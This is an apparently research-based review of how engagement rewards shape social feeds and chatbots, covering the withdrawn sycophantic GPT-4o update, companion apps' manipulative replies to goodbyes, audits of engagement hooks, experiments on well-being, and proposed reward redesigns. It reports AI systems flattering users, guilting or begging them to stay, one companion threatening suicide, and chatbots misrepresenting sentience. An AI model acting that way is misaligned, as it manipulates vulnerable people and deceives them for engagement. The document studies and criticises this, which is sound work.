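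Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, from late March, which took about 24 hours. GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

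OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Staff also mentioned other causes. A Georgetown Law brief quotes a model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes when the brief appeared in July 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

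The A/B result is also ambiguous. HH may have brought people back because it flattered them, or because its other changes made it more useful, and comparing whole versions can't separate the two. But the result does show that people can return more often each day to a product with a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw it within days. Optimising for return visits instead of minutes would not have prevented this launch. OpenAI kept the measure, and in an internal memo in October 2025 it set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

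### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

A reward for minutes or turns goes up if someone who is about to leave sends one more message. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users announced they were leaving in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot logs, and did so more often in longer conversations.

They then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. In a manipulative reply, the companion might suggest that the user was leaving too soon, claim to be hurt, hint at something worth staying for, or pretend to hold the user back physically.

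| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---:|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five average 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so companions evidently don't have to behave this way.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the apps' own, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

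| Reply to the goodbye | Time after the goodbye | Messages after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 16 s | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 s | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 s | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 s | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 s | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 s | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. The paper reports up to 14 times the engagement, a figure that is large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no further messages. Still, a single manipulative sentence added more than a minute of chat on average.

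Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many of the extra messages were polite attempts to leave, and a chatbot trained on turn count would be rewarded for each one.

The last column shows that the most effective hook, the promise of one more thing, had no detectable effect on people's intention to quit. Tracking retention would probably expose a companion that grabs people by the arm, but a company that selected for both long conversations and low churn could weed out such crude tactics and still keep the most effective one.

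These results may not hold in ordinary use. The participants were paid, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they needed to leave. They rated their intention to quit after reading a single exchange, and a hook that intrigues people once might annoy them if they saw it every night.

De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the apps behave like this because of optimisation, the developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. The rates give a reason not to assume that the cause is a reward for engagement. Chai had used reward models to lengthen conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. It may have changed its methods since. Language models also learn from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay, so a user who picks a possessive character may get clingy replies even if the model was never trained on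 turn count.

Selection could produce the same pattern. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from popular characters displayed on screen. If clingy characters keep people chatting longer and the apps promote the most-used characters, clinginess will spread even if nobody trained a model to be clingy.

### Audits of chatbots in 2026

AI companions can put stronger pressure on users in longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is small and includes people recruited because they had posted about their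 experiences, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

Chat logs give some idea of what a reward for length might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages, and for over 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are only correlations, and someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to exchange such messages and to keep talking. But a reward model trained to predict conversation length could still learn the correlation and score declarations of love highly, whether or not they keep anyone talking.

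General-purpose chatbots have improved unevenly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, most rewritten from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked the replies against nine requirements. One forbids "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong the conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. The others cover related behaviour, such as flattery, claiming to have feelings, and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships.

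| Model | Share of all checks failed |
|---|---:|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | about 60% |
| Three Claude Opus models released in 2026 | about 29–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

These rates cover all nine requirements, so they don't measure how often each model used a hook. They are also much higher than they would be in ordinary conversation, because the researchers selected messages that had caused older models to fail.

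xAI's Grok went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, while the Claude Opus models barely changed between February and September 2026. Grok-4.7 came out after the opening messages were public, which may have helped it, but it also did best on longer conversations that the researchers had kept private. Overall, the models failed more often in those conversations. Giving models more time to reason did not help, so Huang and colleagues think the failures come from the social behavior models learn, not from a lack of capability.

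*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable users, found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. Exploratory comparisons suggest that it also asked fewer of people with more depression, anxiety or loneliness. Rewarding turn count alone would tend to encourage more follow-up questions. The paper treats the decline as a failing, because a good question can help a distressed person work through a problem instead of dwelling on it. An audit that counted every follow-up question as an attempt to prolong the conversation would have recorded the decline as an improvement.

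## Measured effects on users' well-being

To study how engagement relates to well-being, most researchers compare heavy users with light ones. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a lonely person may open an app more often for company, and the data would look the same if the app had made them lonely. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared non-experimental estimates with experimental results for the same people, and found that the standard non-experimental methods were biased in unpredictable directions. They cite a review of 226 correlational studies of social media and emotional state, but found only seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week.

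Experiments therefore deserve the most weight. There are several good ones on feeds, while most of the evidence on chatbots is still correlational.

### Paying people to use less

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) review their own experiments, including one in which they paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. They report that an index of participants' well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

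The 2025 paper reports a much larger experiment, run jointly with Meta before the 2020 US presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the relevant app. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks.

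People can also cut down without quitting. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) had about 2,000 American adults install an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, one randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Participants chosen in a second random draw could set daily limits that blocked an app once the limit was reached.

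| What people did | Weeks of lower use before the survey | Change in daily use | Change in well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left Facebook (published 2020) | 4 | – | +0.09 |
| Left Facebook before the election | 5 | −37 min | +0.060 |
| Left Instagram before the election | 5 | −20 min | +0.041 |
| Earned money for cutting down | 3 | −56 min | +0.09 |
| Could set time limits | up to 6 | −22 min | +0.04 |

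All five estimates are positive, and all are less than half of the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. The estimate for time limits is not statistically significant, and the one for Instagram stops being significant after a correction for the number of outcomes in the study. Leaving Facebook before the election moved the median user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. That is 22% of the average benefit of a psychological intervention such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, which is a respectable result for closing an app. (The smallest of the seven earlier estimates was 0.02, from a week off Facebook. With only 151 people, that experiment could not distinguish it from zero.)

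The outcomes differ between rows. In the election experiment, the largest gain was in happiness. People who were paid to cut down reported better concentration and less distraction, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of less screen time. Tracking data from some participants show that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps. Those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way, and their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes a day. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with the apps people used instead. It doesn't show, for example, how someone who switches from Kuaishou to TikTok at eleven would be affected by going to bed earlier.

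The effects of leaving were not statistically different for people with above-median and below-median use. Heavy users gave up more time, so they should have gained more if each minute did the same harm. The biggest difference was by age and sex. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half that and could be zero. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

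Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those who would find it hardest to leave may have refused the money. One person leaving also differs from everyone leaving, because that person's friends are still on the app. A study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 comes closer to measuring the effect on a whole community, and found that Facebook worsened students' mental health. But as Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed then, so a feed ranked by engagement did not cause that harm.

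### How much use people would rather avoid

The time-limit experiment also produced an estimate of how much of people's use comes from poor self-control. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% of those who could set them were still using binding limits in the final weeks. Their use fell by 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests they were unhappy with how long they scrolled.

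The payments showed that use is habit-forming. People who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model, in which limits directly remove 22 minutes of unwanted use a day. Because less use today also weakens the habit tomorrow, the reduction would grow over time to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of total use.

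The 31% depends on assumptions, including that habits fade at a steady rate and that limits remove all of a person's self-control problem. If limits remove only part of it, the true share is higher. But the surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and a button in a settings menu would probably have achieved less.

Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, this is the closest thing to a measurement of the unwanted part of a session. It suggests that time spent was a decent proxy with some users and a very poor one with others. An A/B test that averages over all users would hide this difference.

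The estimated loss from overuse is $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 unwanted minutes a day, that is a little under 30 cents an hour, which fits with the small effects on well-being. Across American users, the loss adds up to about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues compare this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year, so people can overuse an app and still be better off for having it. Like other estimates of consumer surplus, though, these are based on people's choices, so they leave out harm that people haven't noticed.

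The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos had spread to most of these apps.

### Changing the ranking instead

Experiments that have people leave an app remove the good posts along with the bad, so experiments that change only the ranking come closer to testing the effect of an engagement reward.

Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, studied Facebook and Instagram users who got chronological feeds in 2020. These users spent much less time on both apps, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other side did not detectably change. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both apps, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The experiment is poor evidence about their well-being.

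In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked users about life satisfaction. In the summer of 2023, a few months after Twitter published its ranking code, they paid American users to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on subjective well-being.

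The lack of a detected effect is only limited evidence that there was none. Only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the estimate of their change in engagement has a margin of error of 0.11 standard deviations. If the margin for well-being was similar, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook.

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranked feed on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not move them back. They attribute this partly to the ranked feed leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. If effects on well-being persist in a similar way, experiments that only take ranked feeds away from long-time users, as the Facebook and Instagram experiment did, will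 reveal little about how the feeds affected those users when they first got them.

In a third experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some people kept their normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives designed to be better. One favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from reliable sources.

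| Outcome, all five alternatives combined | Change |
|---|---:|
| Hostility between political camps | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Users' ratings of their recent experience | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 min a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 min a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 min a day |
| Well-being | no detectable effect |

This is stronger evidence of little or no effect, because the experiment was precise enough to detect a change of 0.027 standard deviations in hostility. It would probably have detected an effect on well-being as large as the effect of leaving Facebook. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so participants may have seen the altered feeds for only a small part of each day. The alternative feeds were also designed mainly to reduce polarisation, and a feed designed to help people sleep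 might have done better.

In the second row, users' experience got slightly worse with less engagement-driven feeds, mainly with the added news and with posts chosen to challenge political stereotypes. Time on X went up, so X's own ranking had not been maximizing the time users spent there. Milli and colleagues had found that people preferred political tweets from the chronological feed to those that Twitter's ranking chose, but that doesn't mean they will like whatever a researcher substitutes.

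### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial of how talking to a chatbot affects people's social lives. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice instructed to be more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), a daily impersonal prompt (such as how history had shaped technology) or topics of their own choice.

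The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The table gives regression coefficients adjusted for participants' starting levels. The columns use different units, so only the signs can be compared across them.

| Outcome at four weeks | More minutes per day | Engaging voice instead of text, at equal minutes |
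|---|---:|---:|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional dependence | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | −0.04 |

People who used the chatbot more ended up worse on all four measures, but the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, so the extra use may not have caused the worse outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in week two might well talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier in week four, and adjusting for their loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for the breakup. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot and the heaviest user spent 28, so the trial includes almost no one who talks to a chatbot for hours.

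The second column shows favourable results for engaging chatbots among randomly assigned users, but the analysis compares them at equal minutes of use. The engaging voice raised use by about 40%, to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and the analysis leaves out any harm from those extra minutes. The advantages of voice also faded among people who talked for longer. With the neutral voice, heavy users socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

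For the same amount of time spent, people given personal prompts were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. A company that looked for risk only in emotional conversations could miss these heavy users.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole group over the four weeks. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain these changes.

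In a companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotional involvement, such as affectionate language or requests for support. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

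Both groups could also answer a short survey, which drew 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to think of ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice mode had launched first on phones. The study can't show how heavy use affects people, but it suggests that any harm would be concentrated in a small group and hard for a product team to detect from averages.

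### Companion chatbots

On companion apps, what people use the chatbot for seems to matter more to their well-being than how much they use it. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. The survey measured well-being with six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging.

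People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who said they used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among companionship users who used the chatbot more intensively or confided in it more. For the same amount of use, an engagement reward would give equal scores to conversations with an absorbed writer of fantasy stories and an isolated person confiding in a fictional boyfriend.

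Users may not clearly distinguish companionship from other uses of a chatbot. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot. The shared chats averaged about 100 messages per session.

*Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the study, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) summarises it. A single survey cannot support the headline's causal claim. People with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so low well-being may have come first.

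Studies that follow people over time can partly separate loneliness caused by chatbot use from loneliness that led to it. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, published in *Psychological Science*. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for company, and this use seemed to make them lonelier over time. If both are true, a one-time survey will exaggerate the harm, because some of the loneliness it measures was there before people turned to chatbots.

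*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found a weaker pattern. Initial companion use had no direct association with later well-being once the analysis adjusted for initial well-being and later use. People who used a companion intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those with high use at follow-up had lower well-being at that point. This indirect link was small, with coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03 and p-values between 0.025 and 0.048. The association between later use and later well-being also has the same weakness as a one-off survey, because it compares the two at the same point in time.

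*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users of companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. However, longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, which was in turn associated with loneliness. The survey also sorted users into groups, and the two with the most problematic use were "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". The second group suggests that someone can depend heavily on a chatbot and be fairly content.

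### Flattery, advice and chatbots built to help

Some experiments vary what the chatbot does instead of how much people use it. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister and hears that they were right might decide not to phone her, and might return to the chatbot after the next quarrel. A reward for return visits would then reinforce the flattery, as seems to have happened with the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Intentions aren't the same as well-being, though, and the person may still phone their sister a week later.

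Anderson and colleagues cite a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve. This is a problem for using approval as a reward, not only engagement, because following advice is about as strong a sign of approval as a user can give.

Chatbots can help users when they are designed to do so. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI mental health tool, found that people who used it became slightly calmer. Another component of positive mood, which the trial called "well-being", declined in the control group but not among the tool's users. Both standardised effects were only 0.04, and the overall score for positive mood did not change significantly in either group. The tool had no effect on vigour or negative emotions. Its benefits were small, but the trial of general advice found no measurable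 benefit.

### Why nobody has tested the reward directly

The ideal experiment would train two chatbots on different rewards, assign users to them at random, and ask about their well-being months later. Published studies tend to do half of this. Chai randomly assigned new users to different reward models and followed them for thirty days, but measured conversation length and retention rather than well-being. The MIT and OpenAI trial measured loneliness and dependence, but the chatbot's engaging voice came from written instructions, not from training on engagement. For feeds, the experiments by Gauthier and colleagues and Stray and colleagues come closest, since both changed the ranking and asked about well-being. Neither varied one part of the reward on its own, such as the weight on replies or minutes.

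Sample size is one obstacle to measuring these effects. An experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, roughly the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram for five weeks. If one user in twenty answers, each group needs about 126,000 users, which a large app could easily supply.

Changing one weight in a reward affects well-being far less than removing the whole app. If the effect were a tenth as large, detecting it would take a hundred times as large a sample, or about 630,000 survey answers and 12.6 million users per version. Only a few companies could run that experiment, and they would also have to survey people who had stopped using the product, who are the least likely to reply.

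## Changing the reward: surveys, penalties, constraints and delayed outcomes

A company can change a reward by adding terms, bending the ones it has, or limiting how far they can push the system. For a feed, the simplest change adds two terms to the ranking score *S* for user *u* and item *i*:

$$S'(u,i)=S(u,i)+w_s\,s(u,i)+w_q\,q(i)$$

Here *s* is a prediction of how this user would answer a survey question about the item, *q* is a quality score that is the same for every viewer, and $w_s$ and $w_q$ are their weights.

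### Asking people what they thought

Platforms ask a random sample of viewers one question, such as "Was this video worth your time?" They then train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said. In the 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used such surveys.

One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. Predictions this weak are still useful to a feed choosing among thousands of videos. If both predicted and actual answers follow a bell curve, the tenth of videos with the highest predicted answers would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean on actual answers.

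In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey terms improve retention, but some has appeared since. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Of the videos that Meta's older rules of thumb labelled as a match, 48.3% were correctly labelled, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. Meta added the model's prediction to the ranking formula and ran an A/B test with over 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports higher retention.

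Meta's survey term raised engagement, and so did the one in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), where a seven-day test on a short-video platform increased both watch time and survey satisfaction. These results count against the usual objection that surveys reduce revenue. Advertising income depends heavily on how much people use the app, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which studies a different short-video app, a Chinese one with over 400 million daily users. But the results probably make surveys look somewhat better than they are, because companies have little reason to launch or write up a change that made people happier but reduced their viewing time by 3%.

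Another objection is that the answers are noisy, since people skip surveys or tap whatever is nearest. Engineers have started to correct for this. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports gains in retention, time and interactions from reducing bias in satisfaction labels. *DrEM* (2026) adds a correction for noisy predictions to a ranker already trained on questionnaires, which raised time in the app by 0.124% and long-term retention by 0.020%. Some researchers skip the survey and infer satisfaction from behaviour. *MTRec* (2025) does this with a learned "mental reward" and reports about 7% more viewing time, but viewing time can't confirm that viewers were more satisfied, which is why researchers wanted another signal.

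The choice of question probably matters more than the noise. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a large social media app in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions asked whether a post was worth people's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the app for more posts like it. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest match, and best predicted whether people came back the next day. The team so used that question in the ranker, and reports better engagement, retention and content quality over a 14-day test.

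Choosing a survey question because it predicts return visits is sensible for forecasting retention but useless as a check on it, because the results will tend to favor whatever brings people back. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related temptation for platforms to try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a demotion they already wanted to make.

The wording of a survey question also limits what the answers can show. Workshop participants said that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube has used a scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out.

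It is harder for creators to inflate the results of a random survey than to inflate likes. But Meta's survey model uses the main ranker's engagement predictions as inputs, so baiting people into liking a video may also raise the video's predicted survey score.

Survey questions about individual videos don't capture regret about the length of a session. A Kuaishou user who meant to be asleep by eleven might honestly say that all forty videos they watched matched their interests, but still regret watching for so long. Some platforms ask about the previous session when the user next opens the app, which gives the user time to reconsider.

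### Scoring the item itself

A quality score comes from paid raters, from a classifier trained on their labels, or from a fixed rule. One of Facebook's rules, "click gap", compares a website's traffic from Facebook with its traffic from elsewhere. A site that hardly anyone visits except through Facebook may be popular because the ranker promotes it.

In the kitchen example, the friend's photo scored 0.077 under Twitter's 2023 weights, and the complaint about people who buy such kitchens scored 0.28. Suppose a classifier gives the photo a quality of 0.6 and the complaint 0.1. Adding the quality term moves the photo ahead once $w_q$ exceeds 0.203/0.5, or about 0.41. But at that weight, a post with a quality of 0.9 that nobody would click on scores 0.37 and ranks above both. Multiplying the engagement score by quality avoids this problem, because the photo then scores 0.046, the complaint 0.028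 and the post nobody would click on 0.

Losses in engagement can be temporary. When Facebook tested switching off some quality terms, people saw only about 0.4% more posts after a month, and the effect later reversed. Platforms have also changed the engagement weights for particular subjects. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they used modified rankings for political and health content.

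Every classifier makes systematic mistakes, and people who profit from reach will look for ways to exploit them. A score based on who engages is harder to fool. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with one side. Someone gaming this score needs supporters on both sides, or fake accounts that pass for them.

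Stray and colleagues tried a version of this idea in their browser extension, using a language model to find political posts that both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. Across the five alternative feeds, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Only two feeds reduced polarisation significantly on their own, one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Users also rated their experiences slightly worse, so a high quality score can't replace asking users about their experience.

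### Putting a ceiling on minutes and turns

A cap or a declining weight changes the time term directly. Instead of $w_\tau\tau$, the reward contains one of these:

$$w_\tau\min(\tau,c)\qquad\text{or}\qquad w_\tau\sqrt{\tau}$$

where τ is now the total minutes in a session and *c* is the cap. With the square root and a weight of 1, going from 16 minutes to 17 adds 0.12 to the reward, and going from 64 to 65 adds 0.06. With a cap of 30 minutes, the thirty-first adds nothing. The same formulas work for turns.

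Neither version penalises the system for extra minutes. After the cap, a feed earns no further reward for time whether the user stays or leaves, but likes and replies still count in full. A designer who wants the system to favour stopping has to subtract reward for late minutes, as a negative turn weight does for turns with task assistants.

The system can also get around a per-session cap by splitting use into shorter sessions. Under a 30-minute cap, three 20-minute sessions earn 60 minutes of credit, while a single hour-long session earns 30. A feed trained on this reward could earn more by letting people leave and then sending a notification to bring them back. A daily cap removes the advantage of splitting sessions, but it can still give half an hour at 3 a.m. the same credit as half an hour at lunchtime.

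Most published experiments on limits study the limits people set for themselves, which cut use by 16% in the 2020 American trial. If a cap on the reward cut use by as much, an advertising business would lose a noticeable amount of revenue, but a subscription business might not.

Many companies prefer reminders. In August 2025 OpenAI added a pop-up to long ChatGPT sessions that asks whether it is a good time for a break, with buttons for "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company said it would keep tuning when and how the reminders appear. That tuning needs its own metric, because a team that kept whichever reminder reduced time spent the least would end up with the one users ignore most often.

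### Requiring that well-being does not fall

A constraint leaves engagement as the objective but rules out some ways of raising it:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(\pi)\ge W(\pi_0)-\varepsilon$$

*J* is the discounted sum of engagement rewards, *W* is average well-being on some stated measure, $\pi_0$ is the current system and ε is the largest fall the company will accept. In training, engineers usually turn this into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

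$$J(\pi)+\lambda\left[W(\pi)-W(\pi_0)+\varepsilon\right]$$

The algorithm raises λ while well-being is below the limit and lowers it towards zero while well-being is above it, so nobody has to decide in advance how many clicks a gain in well-being is worth. Facebook used the reverse constraint, one that protected engagement, in 2020, when Zuckerberg would accept a fix for misinformation only if it didn't materially reduce "meaningful social interactions".

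*W* is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

A rule that blocks only statistically significant harm would therefore allow nearly every change, and smaller surveys would make the rule easier to pass. A stricter rule requires the company to show that any fall is smaller than ε. If ε is 0.02 standard deviations, a harmless change would need about 31,000 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of passing.

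Small harms can add up. Twenty launches that each lower well-being by 0.01 would all satisfy the constraint, but together they would lower it by 0.2, over three times the estimated benefit of leaving Facebook before the 2020 election. The remedy is to compare the current version with a group that has received none of the twenty launches, as well as with last month's version.

An average can also hide large effects on a small group. A 1% average change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest. YouTube researchers have worked on a recommender that reduces "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, which amounts to a constraint on outcomes for the worst-off group.

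Narrow outcomes are easier to constrain than broad ones. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers but found it hard to improve general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts cut reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no measurable effect on overall well-being. A constraint on sleep disruption or unwanted contact is probably more useful than one on happiness, because a company could tell when it had broken the constraint.

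### Waiting to find out what happened

The best evidence about a chatbot conversation often comes after it ends. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies survey users who have opted in, days or weeks after a conversation, about things like regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Researchers would first use the answers to evaluate chatbots and later, if the measures hold up, to train them.

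The three proposed ways to do the training differ widely in cost. The cheapest is to score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone see the other person's side of a quarrel, though researchers still have to check that the link holds for chatbots. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that led to less regret.

The remaining method trains a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and rewards each reply for changing that prediction. Suppose Φ is the predicted chance that a user will say in two weeks that talking about the quarrel with their sister helped. Without discounting, reply *t* earns

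$$r_t=\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t$$

If Φ starts at 0.4, a reply that tells the user they were right all along might lower it to 0.3 and earn −0.1, while one that helps them plan a phone call might raise it to 0.6 and earn 0.2. When the real answer *D* arrives (1 if it helped, 0 if not), the chatbot also receives *D* minus the last prediction. All the intermediate predictions cancel, and the total is

$$D-\Phi_0$$

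whatever the length of the conversation. The chatbot gets feedback on every reply but earns nothing by dragging things out, which is a large improvement on a reward of 1 per turn. The trick doesn't help with choosing *D*, as Anderson and colleagues point out.

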